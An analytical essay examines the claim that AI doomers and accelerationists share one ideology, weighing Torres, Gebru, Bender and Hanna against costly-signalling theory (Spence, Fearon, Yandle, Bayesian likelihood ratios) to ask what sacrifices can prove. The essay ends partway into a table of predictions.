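# Costly policy commitments as evidence of a real divide between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

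## The claim that AI doomers and accelerationists share one ideology

Since 2023, several critics of the AI industry have argued that the two loudest camps in the debate over advanced AI share one ideology. One camp warns that AI could kill everyone and wants governments to restrain it. The other expects AI to bring enormous abundance and wants governments to keep out of the way. Members of the two camps insult each other in public, and press coverage tends to place them at opposite ends of a spectrum. According to the critics, they are two faces of the same ideology and differ only in whether they dread or welcome the future they both imagine. Proponents of this two-faces thesis do not all mean the same thing by it, so evidence against one version may not count against another.

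### Who the two camps are

The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the people building it have never agreed on what the term means. OpenAI's charter defines it as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”, one of several definitions in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use the word for an AI that “exceeds every human at almost every mental task”. They also speak of a machine smarter than humanity collectively, and Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* objects, with some justification, that these are two different things.

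Safety advocates, whom their opponents call “doomers” or “decels”, support binding limits on advanced AI because they think it might cause a catastrophe. They disagree a good deal about how much to ask for. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, wants an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable. The ban would last until what the blog Astral Codex Ten described as “some distant future when the situation looks more promising”. Many safety advocates, though not all, came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, or through its offshoot longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

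Accelerationists want companies to develop AI fast and with little regulation. The best-known group calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on “effective altruism”. Its founder is Guillaume Verdon, who posts under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and its richest ally is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In his “Techno-Optimist Manifesto”, which Ethan Zuckerman quotes in a Prospect explainer on the two camps, Andreessen accuses people who fear the pace of AI of a “nihilistic wish” for “fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death”.

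Most people who claim that doomers and accelerationists share one ideology belong to a third group, AI ethics researchers, or are close to it. These researchers, like safety advocates, favour regulation, but they tend to think that both camps overstate the speed of progress. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes that they have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or a scam that distracts from present harms. They worry about biased algorithms, disinformation and the treatment of the workers behind AI systems. Both camps talk about godlike machines, so they look alike to researchers who hold these views.

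### “About an inch apart”

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian, once belonged to the community that the thesis describes, writing about AI and the future of civilisation alongside prominent transhumanists in the early 2010s before breaking with them. In 2023 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), introduced the acronym TESCREAL for what they regard as one bundle of ideologies behind the race to build AGI.

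The letters in TESCREAL roughly follow the order in which the ideas appeared, as Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology and gain indefinitely long lives, new senses and far greater intelligence. Extropianism, a libertarian-leaning movement of the late 1980s and early 1990s, was the first organised form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect, and hope to see, a moment when technical change becomes too fast for humans to understand, perhaps because AI is improving itself. Cosmists go further and imagine people merging with machines and re-engineering space and time. Rationalists try to reason better, and their community grew up around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The last three letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

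Torres argues that the seven ideologies belong together because each grew out of earlier ones, often through the same people, until the borders between them disappeared. Gebru and Torres trace the lineage further back in their joint paper. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* states its main contention, which is that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and that the people pursuing AGI use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but says the profit motive is only part of the explanation.

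Torres weakens the argument by defining “TESCREAList” inconsistently in the acronym essay for Truthdig. The word first means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it covers anyone “linked to more than one of these ideologies”. The much looser second definition includes Yudkowsky, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and it makes the claim that the rival camps belong to one movement nearly true by definition.

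Torres makes the fullest argument about the two camps themselves in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an essay on e/acc that Truthdig published in late 2023. Shortly before, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and taken him back within a week, which many reporters explained as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet on each side, accelerationism and EA would sit “about an inch apart”, and from five steps back they would seem to occupy the same spot. AI ethics would be some three feet away from both.

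The two sides are close because they want similar things in the very long run. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, makes a moral case for settling space and holds that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good if its people are well off. Verdon's movement wants interstellar transport and policies that raise both population and output. Both sides want to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher, proposes a further level for the energy of the whole universe. Neither side insists that the beings who do this remain human. Verdon says he has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Ord writes that “forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy”.

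Verdon, relying on a speculative theory in thermodynamics, wants to maximise energy consumption, while longtermists want to maximise value, which on one reading means the total of pleasurable experience. Torres thinks this difference disappears in practice, because consuming the most energy might also be the best way to produce the most value.

The other differences are harder to close, and Torres describes them fairly. Accelerationists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at or near zero. If that is right, regulation can only delay AGI's benefits. Most accelerationists are also libertarians, who would say that even a real danger calls for open competition, because the best defence against one bad AGI is a thousand good ones. Longtermists think that AI safety research lags behind research on making AI powerful, that an AGI built before safety catches up will kill everyone,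 and that governments must therefore slow the builders down. Torres calls these differences “not trivial” but still regards the disagreement, however vicious, as a “family dispute”.

The best evidence for this claim comes from safety advocates themselves. When someone on Twitter asked for a name for people who are e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the existing term was “doomer”. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during Altman's absence, described himself as “basically e/acc on literally everything except the attempt to build a human level” AGI. MIRI itself, Yudkowsky's institute, was founded with the stated mission of accelerating towards AI.

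All of that is good evidence that the two camps share goals and origins. It is weaker evidence about their politics, because the exception that Bensinger and Shear make is what the camps are fighting over. Torres compares them on space, posthumans and growth, where they agree. On whether to ban AI development or leave it unrestrained, they would be far apart. Torres would not deny this, but claims that the first set of issues is the one that matters, and it is for someone who regards the future both camps want as a disaster. Torres, who supports a permanent ban on superintelligence, considers both camps dangerous and credits the bundle of ideologies they share with starting the race to AGI.

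Torres repeated the argument in May 2026, in an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. The dispute had become much more hostile by then. A month earlier someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and the man police arrested had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack; Andreessen wrote of an “apocalypse cult” and posted a picture of Charles Manson. Torres still saw two related camps that differ on timing but “share most everything else”, including the goal of a multigalactic civilisation. In this account, many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence, while the accelerationists think it is.

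That is a stronger claim than the 2023 one, which listed the role of government as a separate difference. It also requires “timing” to cover a large policy disagreement. MIRI's proposed ban has no end date. Banning a technology indefinitely and building it as fast as possible may rest on the same hopes for the year 3000, but no legislature could adopt both policies.

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

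Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives the most useful reply, partly because it concedes so much. Brennan, a rationalist writer and so an interested party, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions: human minds are not special, the future will soon get very strange, AI will do much to determine it, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Outsiders who miss these shared assumptions will find the debate baffling, and Brennan thinks the acronym helps them.

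Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises behind a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on very little, but Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant listening to them would mostly notice their shared premises: citizens choose their leaders by voting, anyone may criticise the people in charge, and the same laws apply to all. The parties share a commitment to liberal democracy, but not one set of opinions. According to Brennan, Torres then treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as if they held the other six, though an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

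From a convinced monarchist's position, Republicans and Democrats really are close together, but the monarchist would be wrong to predict that the two parties will vote alike or that their fights over taxes are for show. Much of the argument over the two-faces thesis is about whether its proponents make the same mistake about AI doomers and accelerationists.

Brennan later told Religion News Service that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because the two have “very similar views in a lot of ways”, and that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan also said that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and free of material want. This contrast is in tension with Brennan's earlier essay, which said that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both took for granted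 a future that gets “very strange very quickly”. Andreessen's own writing does not settle the matter, though in a passage that Torres quotes, he describes AI helping with everything “from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel”, a larger change than the internet brought.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects to the label. He told the same reporter that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and ignores the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit its story. He added that scholars have hardly engaged with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the term is fairly new and its use is growing, that whether it is "polemical" is subjective, and that people have good reason to be upset by a movement so powerful and so often racist. This adequately defends the tone but does not answer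 Lazar's point about the missing history. That point is the one that matters for the thesis, because a history that traces only the strands with a common origin will always conclude that they belong to one ideology.

### Bender and Hanna's argument

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, reach a similar-sounding conclusion through an argument that depends little on cosmism or the Kardashev scale. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) starts from the claim that "AI" is a marketing term for an assortment of unrelated technologies, and that the companies selling them profit when people believe in thinking machines.

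Bender and Hanna open with a forum at the US Capitol in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. The spread doesn't interest Bender and Hanna, because they regard every number as fantasy. They think hype depends on worst-case scenarios as well as rosy ones, and they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of supposedly world-ending technology and blind to harms such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

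Bender put the argument most concisely in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. She said doomers and boosters both believe that AI is a thing and that it is imminent and inevitable, but doomers think it will kill us all and boosters think it will solve all our problems. She called these “the same position with just a different twist at the end”. The newsletter System Malfunction quotes another version, in which both sides also believe AI is “super powerful”.

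The twist is a large one, though. Two chemists who agree that a new drug is potent, but disagree about whether it cures or kills patients, would also disagree about licensing it. "Inevitable" also fits poorly, because people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence must think someone can prevent it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. The word better describes the view of people who warn of extinction but build AI anyway on the grounds that somebody will.

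Those are the people Bender and Hanna mainly have in mind. “Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster”, they write, as quoted by Russell P. Johnson, a scholar of religion, in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. They allow that some who sign public statements about extinction are sincere, but say others are running a con, because warning of a supposed danger is a showy way to advertise power. They name Musk and Altman as seeking investment in their companies, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI as seeking funding for his research centre. Adam Becker, whom Johnson also quotes, judges motives more harshly, saying that technology experts who invoke an AI apocalypse are usually “grifters”. But he thinks that even the sincere ones feed the enthusiasm they are trying to challenge, and that those who predict extinction and those who predict abundance “serve the same interests”. Johnson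 also cites a recent Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon evidently expected to sell Alexa+, its AI assistant, by showing the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining it murdering him in several ways.

The advertisement shows that menace can be good marketing, but not that campaigning for a ban is. Including Bourgon weakens the argument, because the policy his institute proposes would shut down the work that Altman's investors are paying for. Hanna's example in the KQED interview is even weaker. To show that the two camps are often the same people, she said that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of two endings is human extinction, works at OpenAI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024, the year before the scenario was published.

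Senator Bernie Sanders is a harder case. He had begun to warn that humanity could lose control of AI and that the richest people in the world were building “a runaway train with no brakes”. Bender and Hanna devoted part of an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to him, and a guest spoke of his “descent into doomerism”. Nobody supposes that Sanders is trying to attract investment. If his warnings still help the AI companies, they do so against his will and only by affecting what people believe about the technology.

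That effect counts as inflation only if the beliefs are false. Bender said on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in 2025 that AGI is "not inevitable nor possibly even real". *"The AI Con" Con*, a critical review, objects that the book's account of what AI can do would have been about right in 2020 but is now out of date. Anyone who agrees with the review will see warnings about powerful systems as real warnings, even if they also raise a company's share price.

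### Three versions of the thesis

Torres's claim therefore differs from Bender and Hanna's, and a third claim is mixed up with both.

Torres argues that both camps want the same long-run technological future and differ about risk and timing. This **shared-vision version** of the claim is about ends, so it is compatible with both camps being completely sincere and disagreeing fiercely over policy. Zuckerman, who also uses the TESCREAL label critically, writes in Prospect that both camps “sincerely believe” in what they propose.

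According to the **shared-function version**, both camps exaggerate the power of AI, whatever they believe, and so serve the companies that build it. Becker states this most plainly in his remark about serving the same interests. Like Bender and Hanna, he also makes an accusation of bad faith, which needs separate proof. Showing that a safety advocate is honest rebuts that accusation but not the claim about function.

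The **mood-only version** says that the two camps hold the same picture of AI, but one fears what the other welcomes. This is sometimes called a difference of valence, and Bender's remark about the twist at the end comes close to it. Taken literally, it describes few people, because it requires accelerationists to expect the extinction that Yudkowsky predicts and approve of it. An early e/acc website did declare “no affinity for biological humans”, but most accelerationists deny that the extinction is coming, which is a disagreement about facts. The newsletter Slow Boring says there may be “a handful of true accelerationists” who long for machines to supplant humanity, but that the great majority of people who dismiss the doomers are sceptical about AI. Obsolete quotes Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, calling the notion of imminent AGI “a distraction” that had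 been “effectively proven wrong”. Whether or not he is right, he does not share Yudkowsky's picture of AI.

The word "valence" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the psychological sense, a difference of valence means that people judge the same prospect in opposite ways, while political scientists use the word for issues on which everyone judges it alike. In 1963 Donald Stokes separated position issues, on which parties and voters want different things, from valence issues, on which they all want the same thing and argue about who can deliver it. His example was corruption in the American election of 1952. No candidate was in favour of it, so voters had only to decide whom to trust to clean it up.

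Stokes's distinction between valence and position issues suits the shared-vision version of the claim better than talk of moods does. If Torres is right, settling the galaxy is a valence issue for Yudkowsky and Andreessen, because both want it and each thinks the other will lose the chance. Whether a company may train a more powerful model next year is a position issue, because Yudkowsky wants a law forbidding it and Andreessen opposes such a law.

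## What a costly act can and cannot prove

Publicly supporting or opposing an AI law requires almost no sacrifice, and critics such as Becker think that many of the people who warn of extinction do not mean it. One way to answer them is to look for people who gave up money, a career or friendships for their position. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a sacrifice is good evidence of what someone believes. Their reasoning implies that a sacrifice can be excellent evidence of a person's sincerity without being any evidence of how far that person's ideology is from an opponent's.

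### When a sacrifice separates believers from imitators

The basic model comes from the economics of hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked what the employer could learn from an applicant's education, even if schooling did not raise productivity. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* in money, time and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

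Suppose the threshold is 1.5. A less productive worker who reached it would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would get without any education, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker does, because he ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The employer's guess about the two groups is therefore correct, as it would be at any threshold between 1 and 2. If the threshold is below 1, everybody gets the education, and if it is above 2, nobody does, so the employer learns nothing from it.

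Cost alone is therefore not enough. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer is looking for. If the signal cost everyone the same, and everyone faced the same wages, they would all make the same choice.

Spence was not writing about politics, but his reasoning carries over with a small change. Forfeited shares cost the same whoever forfeits them, and what differs between people is how much they get in return. Spence allowed for this in a footnote: education may bring returns other than pay, because people enjoy it or because it confers status, and an analyst should add these to the wage. Let *c* be the cost of a political act, *r* the reputation that a person gains by it, and *v* the value that the person puts on the cause. The act separates believers from imitators only if

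*v*(imitator) + *r* < *c* ≤ *v*(believer) + *r*

In words, the price has to be more than an imitator gets back and no more than a believer gets back.

An employee leaving an AI company might be able to keep $2 million of shares by promising never to criticise it, and some departing OpenAI staff faced a similar choice in 2024. Speaking out would bring admirers, invitations and perhaps a nonprofit job, worth $0.5 million in all. A believer would also pay up to $1.8 million for the freedom to warn people, while an imitator who only likes to look principled would pay $0.1 million. Speaking out is therefore worth $2.3 million to the believer, who gives up the $2 million of shares, but only $0.6 million to the imitator, who keeps them. These figures are invented, and small changes to them alter what an observer can conclude.

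| Case (in $ million) | Imitator's return (*v* + *r*) | Believer's return (*v* + *r*) | Price (*c*) | Who gives up the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Believers only |
| The shares are worth little | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | Both |
| Critics of the company become famous (*r* = 2.2) | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Both |
| The shares are worth more | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | Neither |

Someone who keeps the shares may be an imitator, or a believer who found the price too high. How high the price feels depends on the person's wealth as well as the dollar figure, since giving up $2 million is a much greater sacrifice for an engineer with a mortgage than for a billionaire.

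Another limitation is that *v* measures how much someone wants to do something, not why. An employee who loathes the chief executive might value walking out at $1.8 million without having any view on AI. Spence noted that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not others, because its cost can correlate with one ability and not another. Similarly, giving up a fortune can signal conviction without signaling which larger ideology the conviction belongs to.

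### Sunk costs, tied hands and the effect on onlookers

Forfeited shares are gone whatever their owner does next, but many commitments in AI policy are promises about the future, which are a different kind of evidence. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) drew this distinction for national leaders who want other states to believe their threats. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive from the start. Or the leader can tie hands by making a public threat, which does the leader little harm unless they back down and voters at home punish them for it. Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces the idea of tying hands back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was working in the 1950s on how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend its interests around the world.

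Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats Fearon's distinction as one between signalling and commitment, which had often been confused. Sinking a cost signals what someone already wants, while tying their hands changes their later incentives. A self-binding commitment is a promise or rule that makes it costly for its maker to act otherwise later. A company's pledge to stop training under certain conditions qualifies only if somebody would punish the company for breaking it. If the company can rewrite the pledge without much penalty, it has not tied its hands, and outsiders will learn little about its sincerity until those conditions arrive.

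In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case, which is a good reason to treat Spence's inequality as a guide rather than a conclusive test of sincerity.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek added two kinds of cost by distinguishing when the signaller incurs a cost and whether it depends on what the signaller does next. The signaller incurs installment costs later regardless of what it does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. It incurs reducible costs now but can offset them later by following through. One of Quek's examples is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Real signals usually mix several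 kinds of cost.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has applied these categories to AI. It counts a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as a sunk cost. But a testing facility also fits what Quek calls a reducible cost. If a law later requires tests, a company that has built a facility has already paid part of the cost of complying. This makes its support for such a law more credible, but the law would also give it an advantage over rivals that still had to pay the full cost.

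Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged whether X would carry out the threat. With sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost, but a high cost made it much more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility at the low level too. Participants were judging an imaginary country with no history, so the results show what people find convincing, not who is bluffing. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people with more resolve did sink costs more often, but seeing the signal did not change how likely their opponents were to give way.

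Costly acts can also affect what onlookers believe. People pick up many of their beliefs from others and have reason to distrust mere talk, so they are more easily persuaded by someone who behaves in a way that would be foolish unless the belief were true, such as a churchgoer who gives away money in front of the congregation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays in 2009.

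Henrich's theory is a problem for anyone who hopes to refute the shared-function version of the two-faces thesis by pointing to sacrifices. A researcher who gives up a fortune because AI may kill everyone makes both the danger and the power of the technology more believable to onlookers. Becker complains that even sincere doomers feed enthusiasm for AI. If Henrich is right, those who make sacrifices for their beliefs may feed it most. Whether that is harmful depends on whether AI really is that powerful, which no sacrifice can settle, since people have died for religions that contradict one another.

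### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincerity is hardest to judge when a person's principles and finances favour the same rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard account of such cases. In 1976 Yandle had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some of their representatives feared he would get such rules scrapped. He concluded that businesses often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors and new technology, while the public believes it exists only for the public's benefit.

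Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle looked back on his theory as “perhaps novel but crude”, although by then other scholars had used it to explain subjects ranging from antitrust to the North American Free Trade Agreement.

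Andreessen brought the phrase into the argument over AI in June 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called people spreading what he saw as a moral panic about AI Baptists, and those taking advantage of the panic bootleggers. His account is more generous to safety advocates than Becker's because it allows for sincere ones, but it doesn't help identify them.

What people give up to support a policy can help show whether they are sincere, but the Baptists would fail this test, because a teetotaller who supports Sunday closing gives up nothing. A Baptist who owned a bar and supported the law would give much stronger evidence of sincerity, as would a bootlegger who campaigned for more police. The same scrutiny applies to the other bar owners, who oppose the law. Some may sincerely believe in liberty, but they also stand to profit, so their opposition doesn't prove that they are acting on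 principle. The same is true of an investor in AI companies who opposes restrictions on AI.

### Ten to one on sincerity, even odds on ideology

How much a sacrifice should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sacrifice is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes's rule, the odds on the first hypothesis against the second after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The employers in Spence's model learn this way, revising their probabilities as each new hire turns out to be productive or not.

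Suppose that 20 percent of people who sincerely believe in a position would give up a fortune over the risks of AI, and that 2 percent of people who only pretend to believe in it would too, perhaps because they overestimated what fame would bring them. A believer is then ten times as likely as a pretender to make the sacrifice. After seeing someone make it, an observer who started with even odds that the person was sincere should move to 10 to 1 in favor, a probability of about 91 percent. An observer who started at 20 to 1 against should still put the odds at 2 to 1 against.

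Suppose the observer wants to know whether safety advocates and accelerationists are having a family dispute, as Torres claims, or hold separate ideologies. Torres does not doubt that safety advocates fear an early superintelligence. If they do fear it, 20 percent of them will make the sacrifice whichever description is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing the sacrifice leaves even odds unchanged.

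Collecting more sacrifices doesn't change this. Five people who independently gave up a fortune would multiply the odds that the group consists of believers, and not of poseurs, by 100,000. They would multiply the odds on separate ideologies by 1 five times over. (Even the 100,000 requires real independence. Five colleagues who talk it over and resign together are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.)

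Suppose a critic who alleges a con thinks four in five of the people warning about extinction are poseurs, while a defender thinks four in five are believers. Suppose also that 20 percent of believers and 2 percent of poseurs would make the sacrifice. The critic should then expect 5.6 percent of the group to make it, and the defender 16.4 percent. A sacrifice by someone picked at random from the group therefore favours the defender's view by about 3 to 1. That is real evidence against the accusation of bad faith, but it is well short of the 10 to 1 ratio between believers and poseurs, because the critic already allows for some believers, as Bender and Hanna do.

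### Quarrels between near neighbours

Setting the ratio at exactly 1 for the question about ideology is an assumption, and it is open to an obvious objection. People don't usually give up fortunes over small differences, so when they do give one up in a dispute, it seems that the disagreement must be deep.

That inference assumes that people fight hardest with those furthest from them, and Brennan's remark about Lutherans suggests that they often don't. Brennan told Religion News Service about having friends who work at the AI company Anthropic, knowing others who consider Anthropic part of the problem, and regularly going to parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. People can evidently make so grave an accusation against others in their own social circle. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told the same reporter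 that the quarrels over AI resemble “internecine skirmishes” between denominations, with each side so confident in its view of AI that it thinks the view “justifies almost anything”.

In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published in The Economist in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell also compares the two camps to the sides in a religious schism. He traces both to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people would create superhuman intelligence within about three decades and that ordinary human history would then end, delightfully or horribly.

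Farrell also gives a historical precedent. Two centuries ago, the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. A 21-member “Council of Newton”, drawn from the “elect of humanity”, would direct the advance of science, which Saint-Simon considered the one interest everybody shared. The economist Friedrich Hayek later described how this “religion of the engineers” split into feuding sects. Hayek enjoyed telling the story and had no sympathy for the believers, so he is not an ideal source. A single case also can't show how common such splits are, only that they happen.

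The comparison with Saint-Simon fits accelerationists much better than it fits safety advocates. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) says that the old faith and the new one both promise our descendants the universe if we “let the engineers run things”. Accelerationists more or less promise this, while MIRI, on the safety side, wants governments to stop the engineers. If the two camps do belong to one religion, its members now disagree about whether to trust the engineers.

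All of this weakens the inference that a costly quarrel is a deep one, but it doesn't show that the AI quarrel is shallow. People also make sacrifices to oppose ideologies that are wholly foreign to them. Perhaps costly quarrels are somewhat more common between distant ideologies than between close ones. If they were twice as common, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and a sacrifice would move even odds of a deep divide to 2 to 1. Someone would have to count costly quarrels of both kinds to establish a figure like that, because anecdotes about Lutherans can't show how common each kind is.

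### One policy, two ideologies

People with opposed ideologies can also want the same policy. Torres's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, is a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, yet Torres agrees with them that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. Torres agrees too that a superintelligence beyond human control would probably kill everyone, but doesn't think anyone is close to building one.

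Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Torres on little else. They hold that people could in principle learn to control a superintelligence. Torres sees no reason to believe this and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent safety guarantee for software that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Torres wants to ban smarter-than-human systems forever, while MIRI wrote in 2024 that failing to build them someday “would be tragic”.

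This reflects a disagreement about what is worth saving. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares count our technologically modified descendants as part of humanity, so our species could die out without this counting as "human extinction." Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other and have fun, though Yudkowsky insists that nobody faces that choice. Torres thinks even a controllable superintelligence would be a catastrophe, because the posthumans it made possible would displace our species.

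Torres says the book hides these views. This criticism is somewhat fair to a book for general readers but less fair to its authors, since the line about tragedy comes from a footnote in a report that MIRI published, and Yudkowsky made his remarks in recorded conversations. It matters more for the two-faces thesis that Torres and Yudkowsky would vote the same way on a halt tomorrow. They disagree about whether the halt should ever end, but that would affect a vote only when somebody claimed to have solved the problem of control.

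Such a vote would not show that Torres is a transhumanist, just as bootleggers' support for bans on alcohol sales did not show that they were devout. Likewise, opposite votes by Yudkowsky and Andreessen would not show that they have separate ideologies. Better evidence would come from the reasons people give, what would change their minds, and ideological constraint, which is how well a person's stance on one issue predicts their stance on others.

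### Reading a particular sacrifice

Even on the narrower question of sincerity, we first need to check who bore the cost. Torres mentions that MIRI does not match its employees' 401(k) retirement contributions, and takes this as a sign of how seriously it expects the end of the world. But offering no matching saves money, which an insincere employer would also gladly do. The staff bear the cost, so their willingness to work there is better evidence than the policy, though anyone who really expects to die before retirement will not feel they have given up much. Similarly, when a chief executive supports a law that would hurt the company, the shareholders may bear most of the loss.

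The person who paid may also have expected a profit. Suppose the employee with $2 million of shares gives them up to found a rival company with a 5 percent chance of making its founder $100 million. The expected gain is $5 million, so an imitator who could bear the risk would make the same choice. The employee may be sincere, but leaving is no longer much evidence of sincerity. This depends on the return the person could reasonably expect at the time, even if the company later fails.

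Refunds work in the same way. If the old employer unexpectedly lets the critic keep the shares, the decision to speak out remains as informative as when the critic made it, but it is much less informative if the critic could foresee the refund. With an 80 percent chance of getting the $2 million back, the expected cost of speaking out falls to $0.4 million, less than the $0.6 million the imitator in the earlier example would gain.

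The check people most often skip is asking how many others in the same position did not make the sacrifice. Suppose 500 employees of AI companies say they are worried about extinction, and a writer collects the names of ten who gave up a fortune over it. If 2 percent of poseurs, who only claim to be worried, make that sacrifice, we would expect ten names even if all 500 were poseurs, however strong each story seems as evidence. If half were believers, and 20 percent of believers make the sacrifice, there would be about 55. A writer who stops at ten names would have a list of the same length in either case.

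Both sides can pick their examples after the fact. A defender of the safety advocates can list the people who resigned and leave out those who took jobs building the technology they had warned about. A cynic can do the opposite, and either can stretch the word "sacrifice" once they know who did what. Choosing the group before looking at what its members did avoids this problem. The group could be everyone who received the same exit terms, or every company that a bill would have covered. The people who kept their shares then count as evidence too, although some of them will be believers who could not afford to give them up or who thought that they could do more good by staying.

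## What the shared-ideology claim predicts about policy behaviour

Choosing a group in advance keeps a writer from selecting only the people who fit the argument. The two-faces thesis similarly needs a prior statement of what would count against it. Without one, a proponent can explain a resignation as a disagreement within a shared ideology and a decision to stay as collusion. Its proponents were writing criticism rather than designing tests, so anyone who wants to check the thesis has to infer most of its predictions.

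There are six things to look at. Do people give up large sums for their position (money)? Do they resign or turn down jobs over it (careers)? Do they break with friends and donors over it (allies)? Do the reasons they give on one AI issue predict what they do on the next, even when the result is awkward for them (consistency)? Do they accept limits on their own interests, and keep to those limits when they work against those interests (self-constraint)? Is the conflict between the camps limited to AGI, or do they also fight about medicine, housing and tax (scope)?

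The shared-ideology claim also has to be compared with two rival explanations. According to the real-divide account, the camps' beliefs or values differ deeply enough to shape which policies they support, even when those policies hurt their own interests. According to the interest account, people support the policies that benefit their finances and position, whatever ideology they profess.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a prediction based on something a proponent of the thesis wrote. The rest are inferences, which the proponents might dispute. Cells in the same row with the same letter contain much the same prediction, so evidence on that test cannot distinguish between them.

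| Test | Shared vision | Real divide | Shared function | Interest | Mood only |
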